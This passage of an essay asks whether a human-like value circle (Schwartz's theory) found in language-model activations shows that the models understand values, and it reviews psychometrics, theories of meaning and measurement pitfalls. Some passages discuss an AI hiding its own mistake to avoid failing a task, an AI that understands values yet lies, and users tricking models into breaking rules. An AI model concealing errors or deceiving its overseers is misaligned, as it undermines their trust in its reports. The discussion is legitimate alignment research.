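# Does a Human-Like Structure of Values Inside Language Models Show That They Understand Values?

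## The circle of human values and its appearance in language models

Psychologists use the word "values" for the broad goals that people consider important in life, such as security, pleasure, loyalty or power. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed that these goals form a circle. A person can easily pursue neighbouring values together, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Surveys across the world have since produced much the same arrangement, and his model is now the dominant one in research on values.

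More recently, researchers have found similar arrangements in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word by training on large collections of writing. Suppose that a researcher extracts one direction (roughly, a pattern in the model's internal numbers) for each of ten or twenty values, measures how similar each pair of directions is, and draws the result as a map. Achievement is close to power, stimulation is far from security, and the map roughly reproduces Schwartz's diagram. The weakest claim this match might support is that an observer can recover the relations between values from the model (encoding). A stronger claim is that the model's outputs depend on those relations (use). Two even stronger claims are that the model applies values correctly in new cases (understanding) and that values guide its own conduct (endorsement).

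Psychologists derive the circle of human values from a different kind of data than a single model's internal numbers.

### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz defined values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The first condition separates values from momentary goals such as catching a train. Wanting one's family to be safe, for example, applies at home, at work and when voting. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) add that values stir emotion when activated, motivate behaviour (sometimes unconsciously), supply standards for judging people and events, and take effect through trade-offs against one another.

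Earlier psychologists had mostly catalogued values. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon listed six types in 1931, and Milton Rokeach listed 36 values in 1973. Schwartz instead looked for a rule that would explain how values relate to one another. *Basic human values* (Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, 2007) describes his starting point as the idea that values serve three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordinated social interaction, and the survival of groups. Goals that serve the same requirement tend to go together, and goals that serve different ones may conflict.

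Values come into conflict when people act on them. Rock climbing can satisfy both a wish for excitement and a wish for pleasure, so stimulation and hedonism are neighbours on the circle. Climbing also puts personal safety at risk, so security lies across the circle from stimulation. Similarly, achievement, which concerns one's own success, lies opposite benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is close to. Other pairs, such as benevolence and stimulation, neither help nor hinder each other. These two sit roughly at right angles, and knowing how much a person cares about one gives little indication of how much they care about the other.

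The motives shade into one another like the colours of a colour wheel, so the number of values depends partly on how finely one divides the circle. Schwartz's original theory had ten. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into nineteen and tested the new division on 6,059 people in ten countries. The values in both versions fall into four higher-order groups, which the table lists in order around the circle, with the last group next to the first.

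| Higher-order group | Ten original values | Nineteen refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people (dominance), power through resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Face (protecting one's public image), personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity |
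| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Humility, benevolence as dependability, benevolence as caring, universalism as concern for all people, as care for nature, and as tolerance |

Hedonism, face and humility sit on the borders between groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch assigned each to the neighbouring group it correlated with more highly in most of their samples. The four groups form the circle's two usual axes, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

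The theory makes a claim about the order of the values and none about the distances between them. Researchers in language technology sometimes assume more. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, wanted software that detects values in sentences to make fewer implausible combinations, and they spaced the nineteen values evenly. Numbering the values from 0 to 18 around the circle, they defined the distance between values *i* and *j* as

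d(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|),

which is 0 for a value and itself and 18/19, or about 0.95, for the most opposed pairs. That is a convenient ruler, but a map with the right order and uneven gaps would satisfy Schwartz's theory just as well.

### From ratings to a map

The standard measure of the nineteen values is the Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It contains 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each value. One describes a person who finds it important to have a good time, and another describes a person who cares that the country is secure and stable. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The questionnaire never uses the word "values", which Schwartz and Cieciuch consider an advantage because many people have never put their values into words and find it easy to compare themselves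 with somebody else.

A circle emerges from these ratings in three steps. First, the researcher averages each person's three ratings for a value and subtracts that person's average over the whole questionnaire. This mean-centring removes the difference between people who give high ratings overall and people who give low ones. If Anna rates hedonism 5 and security 3, and her overall average is 4, her centred scores are +1 and −1. If Ben rates them 4 and 6, and his overall average is 5, his centred scores are −1 and +1.

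The second step is to correlate the centred scores across people, for every pair of values. In a population full of Annas and Bens, those who score high on hedonism score low on security, and the correlation is negative. Nineteen values yield a table of 171 such correlations. In the third step a computer program turns the table into a picture by multidimensional scaling: it places nineteen points on a plane so that highly correlated values lie close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. (Both the centring and the scaling can influence how circular the picture looks, a difficulty that belongs to the discussion of measurement.)

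Schwartz and Cieciuch applied this procedure to the largest set of PVQ-RR data published up to then, collected from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. They pooled the correlation tables, giving each group equal weight, and scaled the result. The nineteen values came out in exactly the predicted order, but they were unevenly spaced, and societal security sat somewhat inside the ring. People who care about the stability of society also tend to care about the welfare of everyone, which draws societal security towards universalism.

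The map for a single group is less tidy than the pooled one. Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated each group's map to fit the pooled map and computed a coefficient of congruence for each of its two dimensions, where 1 means perfect agreement and a coefficient above 0.90 counts as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which separates social from personal concerns. On the second, which separates growth from self-protection, 40 matched, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) fell below 0.85. Cultures therefore vary, though modestly on this measure. Because the pooled map is an average of the same groups, the coefficients measure how much the groups resemble one another. The evidence for the theory's ordering of values comes from the pooled map.

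Some of the nineteen values were measured more reliably than others. The three items for humility agreed so poorly with one another that the scale met the study's modest standard of reliability in only four groups, though humility still appeared where the theory places it. Studies of language models routinely use this pooled map as their human benchmark, so a model that misplaces humility is being compared with a position based on poor measurement in humans.

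The circle also differs from value priorities, which are how important a person or group rates each value relative to the others. Priorities have their own regular pattern. In the median group, people rated caring for those close to them about 0.8 points above their personal average and dominance over others 1.4 points below it. The circle does not depend on this ranking because it describes which values rise and fall together, so a ruthless executive and a hospice nurse may rank their values in nearly opposite ways and both fit it. A language model could likewise match the human circle while having priorities unlike those of any human group, or have human-like priorities without matching the circle.

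### Across people and within one person

A correlation across people can arise without any conflict inside anyone. People who own skis may own few surfboards because they live in the mountains. Similarly, stimulation and security could end up on opposite sides of the map because some people grow up in adventurous families and others in cautious ones. Schwartz makes the stronger claim that the two values conflict within the individual, who cannot easily pursue both at once. Whether the circle also exists within individuals matters for the comparison with language models, because the geometry of a model's activations lies within a single system.

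Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, addressed this with unfolding, a method that places people and values on the same map, with each person as near as possible to the values they rate highly. If the circle holds for individuals, a person's position should account for their whole profile. Someone near stimulation, for example, should also rate self-direction fairly high and security low. The method does not presuppose a circle, so the data could have failed to produce one. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, the values formed clear circles largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. This is evidence against the skis-and-surfboards explanation but does not fully rule it out, because everyone shares one map and each person contributes only one set of answers.

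Repeated measurement gets closer to the individual. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, asked 374 people to report by phone, seven times a day for a week, what they had just been doing and which values had mattered to them while doing it. Across the 13,873 reported acts, the circle appeared only for acts people had chosen freely, as one would expect if it comes from choosing between goals. The phone survey covered only nine of the nineteen values, so it tested a coarser circle than the PVQ-RR does. Its ranking of values also differed substantially from the ranking questionnaires give. Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, reports that the momentary importance of values varied more within persons than between them.

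A follow-up, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle's *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (2021), distinguished four structures that people tend to conflate as "the value circle". They come from correlating either lasting or momentary values, either across people or within individuals. All four structures were stable over time but matched Schwartz's model only partly. The paper argues that the structure of momentary values within individuals is closest to what the theory is about. Researchers, however, compare language models almost entirely with human data on lasting values across people.

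Changes in people's values also fit the circle. In *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), Bardi and colleagues found that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values rise slightly in importance and conflicting ones fall. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues produced such shifts experimentally in *Changing, priming, and acting on values* (2009). When they changed one set of values, compatible values became more important to participants and opposed values became less important. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed some values and measured the effect on others.

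The circle is also clearer in some people than in others. In *Development of intra-individual value structures in middle childhood*, Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch estimated how closely each child's values followed the predicted pattern among 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 in 12 countries. The match was closest at ages nine and ten and weaker before and after. A second study, which measured 629 children three times at yearly intervals, confirmed this age trend.

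### Motives or word meanings?

Pakizeh and colleagues describe a rival explanation of the human circle that does not depend on populations. A person filling in a value survey might consult their motives for only the first few items, then answer the rest by the meanings of the words, rating near-synonyms alike and near-opposites differently. The circle would then reflect how the words are related in meaning. This is a methodological worry in studies of people, but it is an obvious candidate for the whole explanation of the circle in language models, which learn from words.

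Pakizeh and colleagues tested the circle of values by timing judgements. In their first experiment, 44 students saw values in pairs and rated the importance of each in turn. If two values are linked in memory, rating the first should speed up rating the second. Students rated the second value faster when it was close to or opposite the first on the circle than when the two were unrelated. A second experiment asked 52 students which of two values mattered more to them. They took longest to choose between close values and were quickest with opposed ones, as expected if compatible values tend to be similarly important and therefore hard to choose between.

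The third experiment compared the two explanations. Forty-eight students repeated the first task and then rated how related in meaning each pair was. Relatedness in meaning sped up judgements, but the effect of position on the circle remained nearly as large as before once the analysis took meaning into account. Pakizeh and colleagues concluded that motivational relations have an effect beyond that of word meaning.

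The result is suggestive, but the evidence is limited. All the participants were students at one university, and everyone saw the same twenty or so pairs, so peculiarities of those pairs could account for part of the effect. A single rating of "related in meaning" also handles opposites poorly, since one person may call *freedom* and *obedience* closely related and another may call them unrelated. The experiment does establish that both sources contribute to the circle in people. The circle is therefore partly semantic even in humans, and finding it in a system trained on text cannot by itself indicate that anything like motivation lies behind it.

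### The same picture inside a language model

A language model represents text as lists of numbers. An embedding is a list that represents a word or a sentence, and training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each of its successive layers as it processes a text. Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, but an example with two is enough to show the idea.

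Suppose that neutral sentences produce the activation (1, 1) on average, and that sentences about people who crave excitement produce (4, 1). The difference, (3, 0), is a value direction for stimulation. Moving along it takes the model from neutral text towards text that expresses the value. If sentences about pleasure average (3, 2) and sentences about safety average (−1, 2), subtracting the neutral average gives (2, 1) for hedonism and (−2, 1) for security. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles, and −1 for exact opposites. The similarity is about 0.9 for stimulation and hedonism, about −0.9 for stimulation and security, and −0.6 for hedonism and security. With nineteen values, the researcher gets a table of 171 pairwise similarities, the same size as the human one, and can feed it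 to the same scaling program.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's activations. While the model is composing a reply to a question about weekend plans, the researcher adds (3, 0) to its activations, so that (1, 2) becomes (4, 2). If the direction affects the value it is named after, the reply should be more likely to suggest paragliding and less likely to suggest a familiar restaurant. The researcher can then check whether the model also expresses hedonism more and security less, much as Maio and colleagues checked the rest of the circle after changing one part of it.

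The two tables look alike, but their numbers mean different things. A human entry of −0.5 for stimulation and security would mean that people who care more than others about stimulation tend to care less about security. The same figure in a model would mean that sentences expressing the two values shift its activations in partly opposite ways. The model's figure doesn't come from ratings or involve variation between individuals.

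Embedding methods are even further from the human procedure because they involve no answers to the questionnaire. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, gave embedding models only the text of the 57 PVQ-RR items. After they subtracted the average embedding of all the items, similarities between the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the corresponding similarities from 53,472 human respondents. The wording of the questionnaire thus carries much of the structure found in people's answers.

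Questionnaire studies most closely follow the design of the human research. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) had six language models complete the PVQ-RR in hundreds of separate sessions and correlated the scores across sessions, as Schwartz and Cieciuch had correlated them across people. With ordinary instructions, the sessions did not resemble a human population. When each prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, the correlations came close to the human circle. The "people" in this comparison are characters played by one model, so the result concerns how well the model portrays people with different values, not which values, if any, govern it without an assigned character.

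## What it would mean for a model to understand a value

A model that can portray both cautious and adventurous people must have learned something about how values relate to each other. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what more it would need to understand values. Under some of their theories, a match with the value circle is direct evidence of understanding, while under others it is close to irrelevant.

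### Four claims and one dilemma

Encoding, use, understanding and endorsement differ in what would count for and against them.

| Claim | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: an observer can read value relations off the model | The same relations appear with new texts, more strongly than in control data | The relations vanish with new wording, or appear just as strongly in an untrained network |
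| Use: the model's outputs depend on those relations | Altering the relations inside the model changes its outputs as the circle predicts | Outputs stay the same, or a random change of equal size has the same effect |
| Understanding: the model applies values correctly in new cases | Its judgements follow the relevant facts of unfamiliar cases | Its judgements follow surface wording and fail when familiar phrases are missing |
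| Endorsement: values guide the model's own conduct | It acts on the value in many settings, even at a cost to its other goals | It explains the value correctly and then acts against it |

Suppose that Dana asks a colleague to tell their manager that she was ill on Tuesday, when in fact she was at a job interview. Covering for her would be loyal but dishonest. This conflict is hard to place on the circle, because Schwartz's 1992 survey listed honesty and loyalty under the same value, benevolence. People who care more than others about one tend to care more about the other too, but knowing this doesn't help the colleague decide what to tell the manager.

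To test for encoding, a researcher could compute the model's directions for honesty, loyalty and power from sentences that express each. Suppose honesty and loyalty have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and each has a similarity of −0.2 with power. If sentences by other writers, using different vocabulary, give similar figures, the model encodes the relation, unless a network with random weights gives them too. In that case, the figures come from the sentences or the method.

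To test whether the model uses the loyalty direction, the researcher adds it while the model advises Dana's colleague. If the model now recommends covering for her more often, the direction affects its output. The claim about relations needs more evidence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that an experiment can show that a model depends on certain activations without testing whether it depends on the relations between them. Here the researcher would have to show that the closeness of honesty and loyalty matters. For example, they could move the two directions apart and check whether adding the loyalty direction still makes the model's advice more honest in cases where the two values agree.

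A model's understanding shows in how it responds when details of the case change. If Dana asks her colleague only to say nothing, the colleague can be loyal without lying. If Dana's absence left a patient unattended, the manager has a stronger claim to the truth. Changing the company's name should make no difference. A model that has only learned to associate "friend" and "cover for" with loyalty will treat staying silent and lying alike. Reasonable people disagree about the right advice, so the test is whether the model recognises what each value requires and which facts affect that.

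Testing whether a model endorses honesty requires putting the model itself in the colleague's position. For example, Dana might ask it to enter a sick day in the team calendar it manages, or it might find a mistake in its own report and know that admitting it means failing its task. Admitting the mistake once is weak evidence of endorsement, since the model may be following an instruction to report errors. Hiding it would count against endorsement, however well the model can write about honesty.

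### Meaning as a web of relations

Conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, is the account most favourable to a geometric match. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend it with the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a scent exchanged by intelligent ants, because what makes it a stamp is its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that "justice" has meaning although it refers to no object.

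Values seem well suited to this account. Nobody can point to loyalty, and explaining it means talking about friends, promises, betrayal and what people give up for one another. If such connections constitute the meaning, then we should look for meaning in a model in how its internal states relate to one another, as Piantadosi and Hill conclude. Relations among values that match the human circle would then be part of that meaning.

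However, it is a small sample. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. A table of similarities can place honesty near loyalty, but it cannot show that a lie told out of loyalty is still a lie, or that "loyal to a fault" is a criticism. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models have complete human concepts, and they list knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words among the things missing. That is a serious gap for value concepts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which rejects their defence of models, describes a concept's role as its part in a person's reasoning or in guiding her actions. Much of a value concept's role is in guiding actions, which similarities between directions do not capture.

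Another objection is that relations alone do not determine what the related things are. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) observes that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something else must determine which one fits our world. For example, if the value circle is reflected so that stimulation and security trade places, every value keeps the same neighbours and the same opposite. If the values are evenly spaced, only the labels distinguish the reflected circle from the original, and the researcher supplies those labels by choosing which sentences count as expressing security.

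Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a richer web of relations has fewer such mirrored versions. Security is also related to locks, insurance and fear in ways that stimulation is not, so the mirrored version would soon stop fitting. They hold that the right relations are enough to work out what a word refers to. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it relies on the whole web, and a map of ten or nineteen values leaves out nearly all of it.

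### Contact with the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions speakers use them to convey, which lie outside language. Understanding a sentence means recovering the intention from the words. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn this relation, because the intentions never appear in its training data.

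Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable linking two castaways on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only send vague praise, and when she asks for help against a bear, it has no useful advice. GPT-2, a language model of the time, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear emergency.

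That part of the argument is weaker now. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they therefore retell the story with an octopus that replies so well that the castaways might never notice the switch. Models have improved greatly since. Because the revised octopus doesn't visibly fail, the case against its understanding depends on the intuition that its messages mean nothing to it. Anyone who shares that intuition shouldn't take a value circle in a model trained only on text as evidence of understanding, since the circle would be one more pattern among words.

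Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a matching structure is not enough, because such matches are too easy to find. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding", including links from words to other words and links from words to sensory experience. They argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, solves the problem, and they think a model trained on text can have it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who have handled it. Models learn from the same chain. Many models are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, partly for truthfulness, which gives them a task where success depends partly on what the world is like. *The Vector Grounding Problem* does not claim that such models understand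 anything. It says that grounding may be a step towards understanding but is unlikely to be sufficient for it.

On this account, a model's representations of values are grounded mainly by the history that links the model to the world, and their geometry adds little by itself. That history differs between values. Human raters commonly use honesty as a criterion but not loyalty, so the case for grounding is stronger for the model's representation of honesty, even if the two representations are close together.

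Researchers are not close to a consensus on whether language models can understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could do so in some non-trivial sense.

### Patterns that a system uses

A third family of accounts focuses on what a pattern does inside the system. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023. Under these criteria, a pattern of activation represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent, which would explain some of the system's failures. The paper's own account includes conditions much like the first two but doesn't require the third for identifying representations. A probe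 that reads honesty off a model's activations tests only whether they carry information about honesty, which isn't enough to show that the model represents it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply similar standards to a well-known case. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When they forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, and it can be wrong, as this false claim shows. To meet the same standards, a loyalty direction would have to respond to loyal acts in texts that never use the word, respond less to friendship in general, and change the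 model's advice when a researcher alters the direction.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a model that demonstrably uses a circle to calculate. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a loop of 113, the way hours add up on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network learned to represent each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining their rotations, which automatically wrap around at 113. It uses several circles at once to make the answer precise. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the components involved and, separately, by disabling everything else. A plot of value directions, by contrast, only shows similarities, and it could come out circular even if the model never compares one value with another.

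The game of Othello provides a closer parallel to the value circle. Researchers trained a model on written lists of moves, without showing it a board, and found that probes could recover the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model therefore uses its record of the individual squares. Beckmann and Queloz then plotted the directions for the squares and saw the board's grid, with neighbouring squares side by side. They caution that nobody had shown that the model relies on this layout, and that an earlier control analysis, in which the probes learned from randomly transformed lists of moves, had produced a weaker, jumbled version of it. Likewise, a model may rely on its directions for honesty and loyalty without relying on the circle they form.

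In the Othello research, the first attempt to find the board with linear probes failed because the researchers looked for black and white discs. A second team succeeded with linear probes by looking for "mine" and "yours". Sceptics who find no value circle may likewise have looked for the wrong categories.

A model whose internal structure of values resembles the human one may rely on that structure or on another that is similar to it. Williams names two rival explanations for any such match. It may be a coincidence, or the model may rely on a pattern in language that happens to mirror the pattern in the world. He proposes pushing the model's internal geometry closer to each structure in turn and seeing which change improves its performance more. This requires cases where the two structures differ, as when texts mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. For values, the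 researcher would need pairs of values that are close in people's priorities but distant in text, or the reverse.

Williams adds that what counts as better performance depends on the model's training. A base model is trained to predict what people write, so if Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków, completing "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still be a success. The same answer would be a failure for a model that people had rewarded for true answers. A base model that reproduces common prejudices about who deserves loyalty is also performing well at prediction.

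Functional accounts are weakest in how far they generalise from the cases tested. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of good mechanisms and crude shortcuts that run in parallel. For example, some models contain a circuit that tracks whether an argument is logically valid, yet they accept valid arguments less often when the premises are absurd, because other mechanisms that respond to content outweigh the circuit. So even if an experiment found that a model used a genuine representation of loyalty in twenty dilemmas, the model might still answer the twenty-first by matching phrases.

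### Learning values from text

If a language model is trained on text alone, any value structure inside it largely reflects what people have written. People often conclude that no such finding shows understanding, because a reflection is not understanding. That conclusion follows only if nothing learned from text can amount to understanding, which is hard to defend.

People also learn values partly from language. Children hear stories about faithful friends and are scolded for tattling, and adults who have never served a feudal lord can work out what a vassal's loyalty required. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text carries traces of the concepts that produced it, much as the Moon's movements carry traces of gravity, so a learner may be able to reconstruct some of those concepts from text.

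Early in training, the network that learned addition on a loop had memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. After some 10,000 passes through the same examples, it had a general method and got nearly all the new sums right. The data were identical at both stages, so their origin cannot distinguish memorising from calculating. Researchers had to tell the two apart by looking at what the network did with new sums and how it worked inside.

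The sceptic has a better argument than the general one from origin. A child who learns about loyalty from stories also has friends and is sometimes betrayed, and the reaction-time experiments of Pakizeh and colleagues suggest that motivation, as well as word meaning, contributes to the circular structure of human values. A model trained only on text may lack that contribution from motivation. Researchers can look for the effects of this specific lack, whereas the argument from origin would settle the matter without any experiment.

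### When a match counts as evidence

Where a model's value structure came from does not rule out understanding, but it does affect how much a match with the human structure can show. If ordinary regularities in text are enough to produce a value circle (a later section examines whether they are), then models that understand values and models that do not will both tend to have one. A match supports a stronger claim, such as that the model understands values, only to the extent that the match is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

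Bayes' rule states this exactly:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the claim is true) / P(match if the claim is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of models that understand values would show the circle, and so would 90% of models that do not. Someone who thought a model was 50% likely to understand values should raise that estimate to about 51% after seeing the circle. If another experiment's predicted result would occur in 70% of models that understand values and 10% of those that do not, seeing that result should raise the same estimate from 50% to about 88%. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how rarely a model without understanding would produce a human-like map, and much less on how closely the map resembles the human one.

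With the same numbers, nearly every model would have a circle, but its absence would be more informative than its presence. The circle would be missing from 5% of models that understand and 10% of those that do not, so its absence would lower the undecided person's probability that a model understands from 50% to 33%.

A circle that holds up with new texts and is absent from untrained networks would be strong evidence that the model encodes the relations between values, because it would be very surprising otherwise. It would be only weak evidence that the model uses those relations to judge a case like Dana's, because the circle would be much less surprising in a model that encoded them but never used them that way.

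### Understanding and caring

Someone can understand a value without endorsing it. A con artist, for example, may know exactly which victims prize loyalty and how far they will go for a friend. People who work on AI safety have long disputed whether advanced AI is likely to understand human values in this way. Matthew Barnett reopened the dispute in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned for years that human values are too complex to write into a machine.

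Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values, one that provides an explicit and accessible way to tell good outcomes from bad, and one that cares about bringing good outcomes about. The second goes beyond the first because an AI that understands human values could still lie or keep quiet. Barnett argued that when asked, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person, though he did not argue that it cared about them. He concluded that getting an AI to tell good outcomes from bad had turned out to be an easier part of the problem than the institute had expected.

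Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He thought the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, not just into its predictions. Another critic compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The call also gives access to human values, but nobody thinks it makes a powerful AI safe. Defenders of Barnett's position answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context, while a language model built into the system could share its whole train of thought.

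Yudkowsky's distinction applies to the value circle. To predict what Dana's colleague will write to the manager, a model needs to know how loyalty and honesty influence people in that position. A circle of values could be entirely part of this knowledge of other people and still look the same on the researcher's map. Barnett's notes quote a comparison from the institute's research agenda: people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction understand that purpose, but they do not turn against contraception because of it.

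One commenter asked sceptics who assert that a model only predicts preferences and has none what they had observed that would be likelier if they were right. The question is fair, and it applies the same evidential rule to the sceptics' claim. Neither the circle nor the fact that a model was trained on prediction settles whether it has preferences. A sceptic in the same discussion answered that a complete emulation of a human brain would convince him that an AI cared about something, and that current models are nowhere near this. By that standard, hardly any experiment on today's models could count as evidence that they care about anything.

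Vojta Kovarik, another participant, offered a standard that researchers can apply now. He granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether that caring carries over correctly to new situations and survives much stronger pressure to achieve a goal. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could build models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate input and output filters.

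## How a match with the circle is measured, and how measurement can create one

A model without human-like value relations could still match the value circle, and how easily it does so depends on the method as well as the model. Producing a map of values from a collection of texts takes several steps, and some of them can make the map more circular than the model's own geometry.

### From texts to a score

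The researcher first needs texts that express each value and comparable texts that don't. For *Steering Geometry* (2026), Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues assembled about 26,000 examples covering Schwartz's nineteen values and a twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", that language-technology researchers added. Each example pairs a question with one answer that appeals to the value and one that is neutral about it. Most of the value-laden answers come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. A language model wrote the neutral answers to go with them.

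The next step is to compute a direction, or vector, for each value by subtracting the average activation for the neutral answers from the average for the value-laden ones, at one layer of the model. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to models' answers to real users' queries. A second model sorted these answers by whether they expressed a given value.

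The resulting vector contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts on average. In *Steering Geometry*, people wrote most of the value-laden answers and a machine wrote the neutral ones, so all 20 vectors may partly reflect the difference between human and machine prose. To remove what the vectors have in common, the researcher subtracts their average from each one (mean-centring), then computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives a table with 190 entries.

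The score comes from comparing this table with a reference. Abootorabi and colleagues built theirs from the theory, by placing the 20 values at intervals of 18° and taking the cosine of the angle between each pair:

T(i, j) = cos(18° × min(|i − j|, 20 − |i − j|)).

Neighbouring values get 0.95, values five steps apart get 0, and opposites get −1. Like Yeste and Rosso's ruler, this table assumes that the values are evenly spaced. Pellert and colleagues instead used the correlations among Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents, which have the uneven gaps of real data but also its weaknesses, such as humility. The score is usually a correlation between the two tables. A rank correlation compares only the order of the pairs, from most to least similar. That suits a theory that doesn't specify distances, although a circle with the right order but uneven gaps would still score somewhat lower.

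Researchers often also draw a map and fit it to the reference circle by Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales the map to bring it as close to the circle as possible. They usually report the quality of the fit as R², which is 1 for a perfect match.

### The limits of similarity tables

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems through their tables of pairwise similarities. It became popular in neuroscience because it doesn't require matching individual parts. A monkey's brain and an artificial network have no neurons in common, but a researcher can show both the same pictures, measure how differently each responds to every pair, and correlate the two tables. The method is attractive for studying values for the same reason, since a language model and a population of survey respondents have even less in common.

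A table records only how far apart the responses are, not what makes them differ. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues constructed two systems that transform their inputs in very different ways. The systems' tables were highly correlated when the inputs represented birds and bicycles, but had a low correlation when the inputs represented dogs and aeroplanes. The tables agreed in the first case because two different kinds of distance happened to coincide in the chosen inputs.

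Texts about values contain many such coincidences. Arguments that appeal to tradition or conformity tend to mention parents, elders and religion, while arguments for stimulation are more likely to mention travel. A system that tracked only these topics could produce much the same table as one that tracked the motives behind the arguments.

Even a network that has learned nothing can reproduce similarities among its inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared image-recognition networks on 20 pictures and found that two networks with random weights appeared very similar, because similar pictures produced similar activations in both. The paper proposes removing the part of each network's similarity table that is explained by similarity among the inputs, then comparing the rest.

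The method can also miss a real resemblance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even. By this measure, they looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features. Simple features can dominate the activations, and the distances then mostly reflect those features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs contain symmetries, networks that do the same job equally well can have quite different tables. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) concludes, for a simple class of networks that researchers can analyse exactly, that the tables reliably reflect what a network does only when constraints on the network leave a single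 possible table for each task. A model that lacks a visible value circle may therefore still have learned how values relate.

### What a probe can and cannot detect

Probes are a narrower test than similarity tables. To build one for security, a researcher trains a simple classifier to distinguish the activations for sentences that express security from those for other sentences. A linear probe classifies each activation using a weighted sum of its numbers. The weights form a direction, so researchers can also compare probes for different values by cosine similarity.

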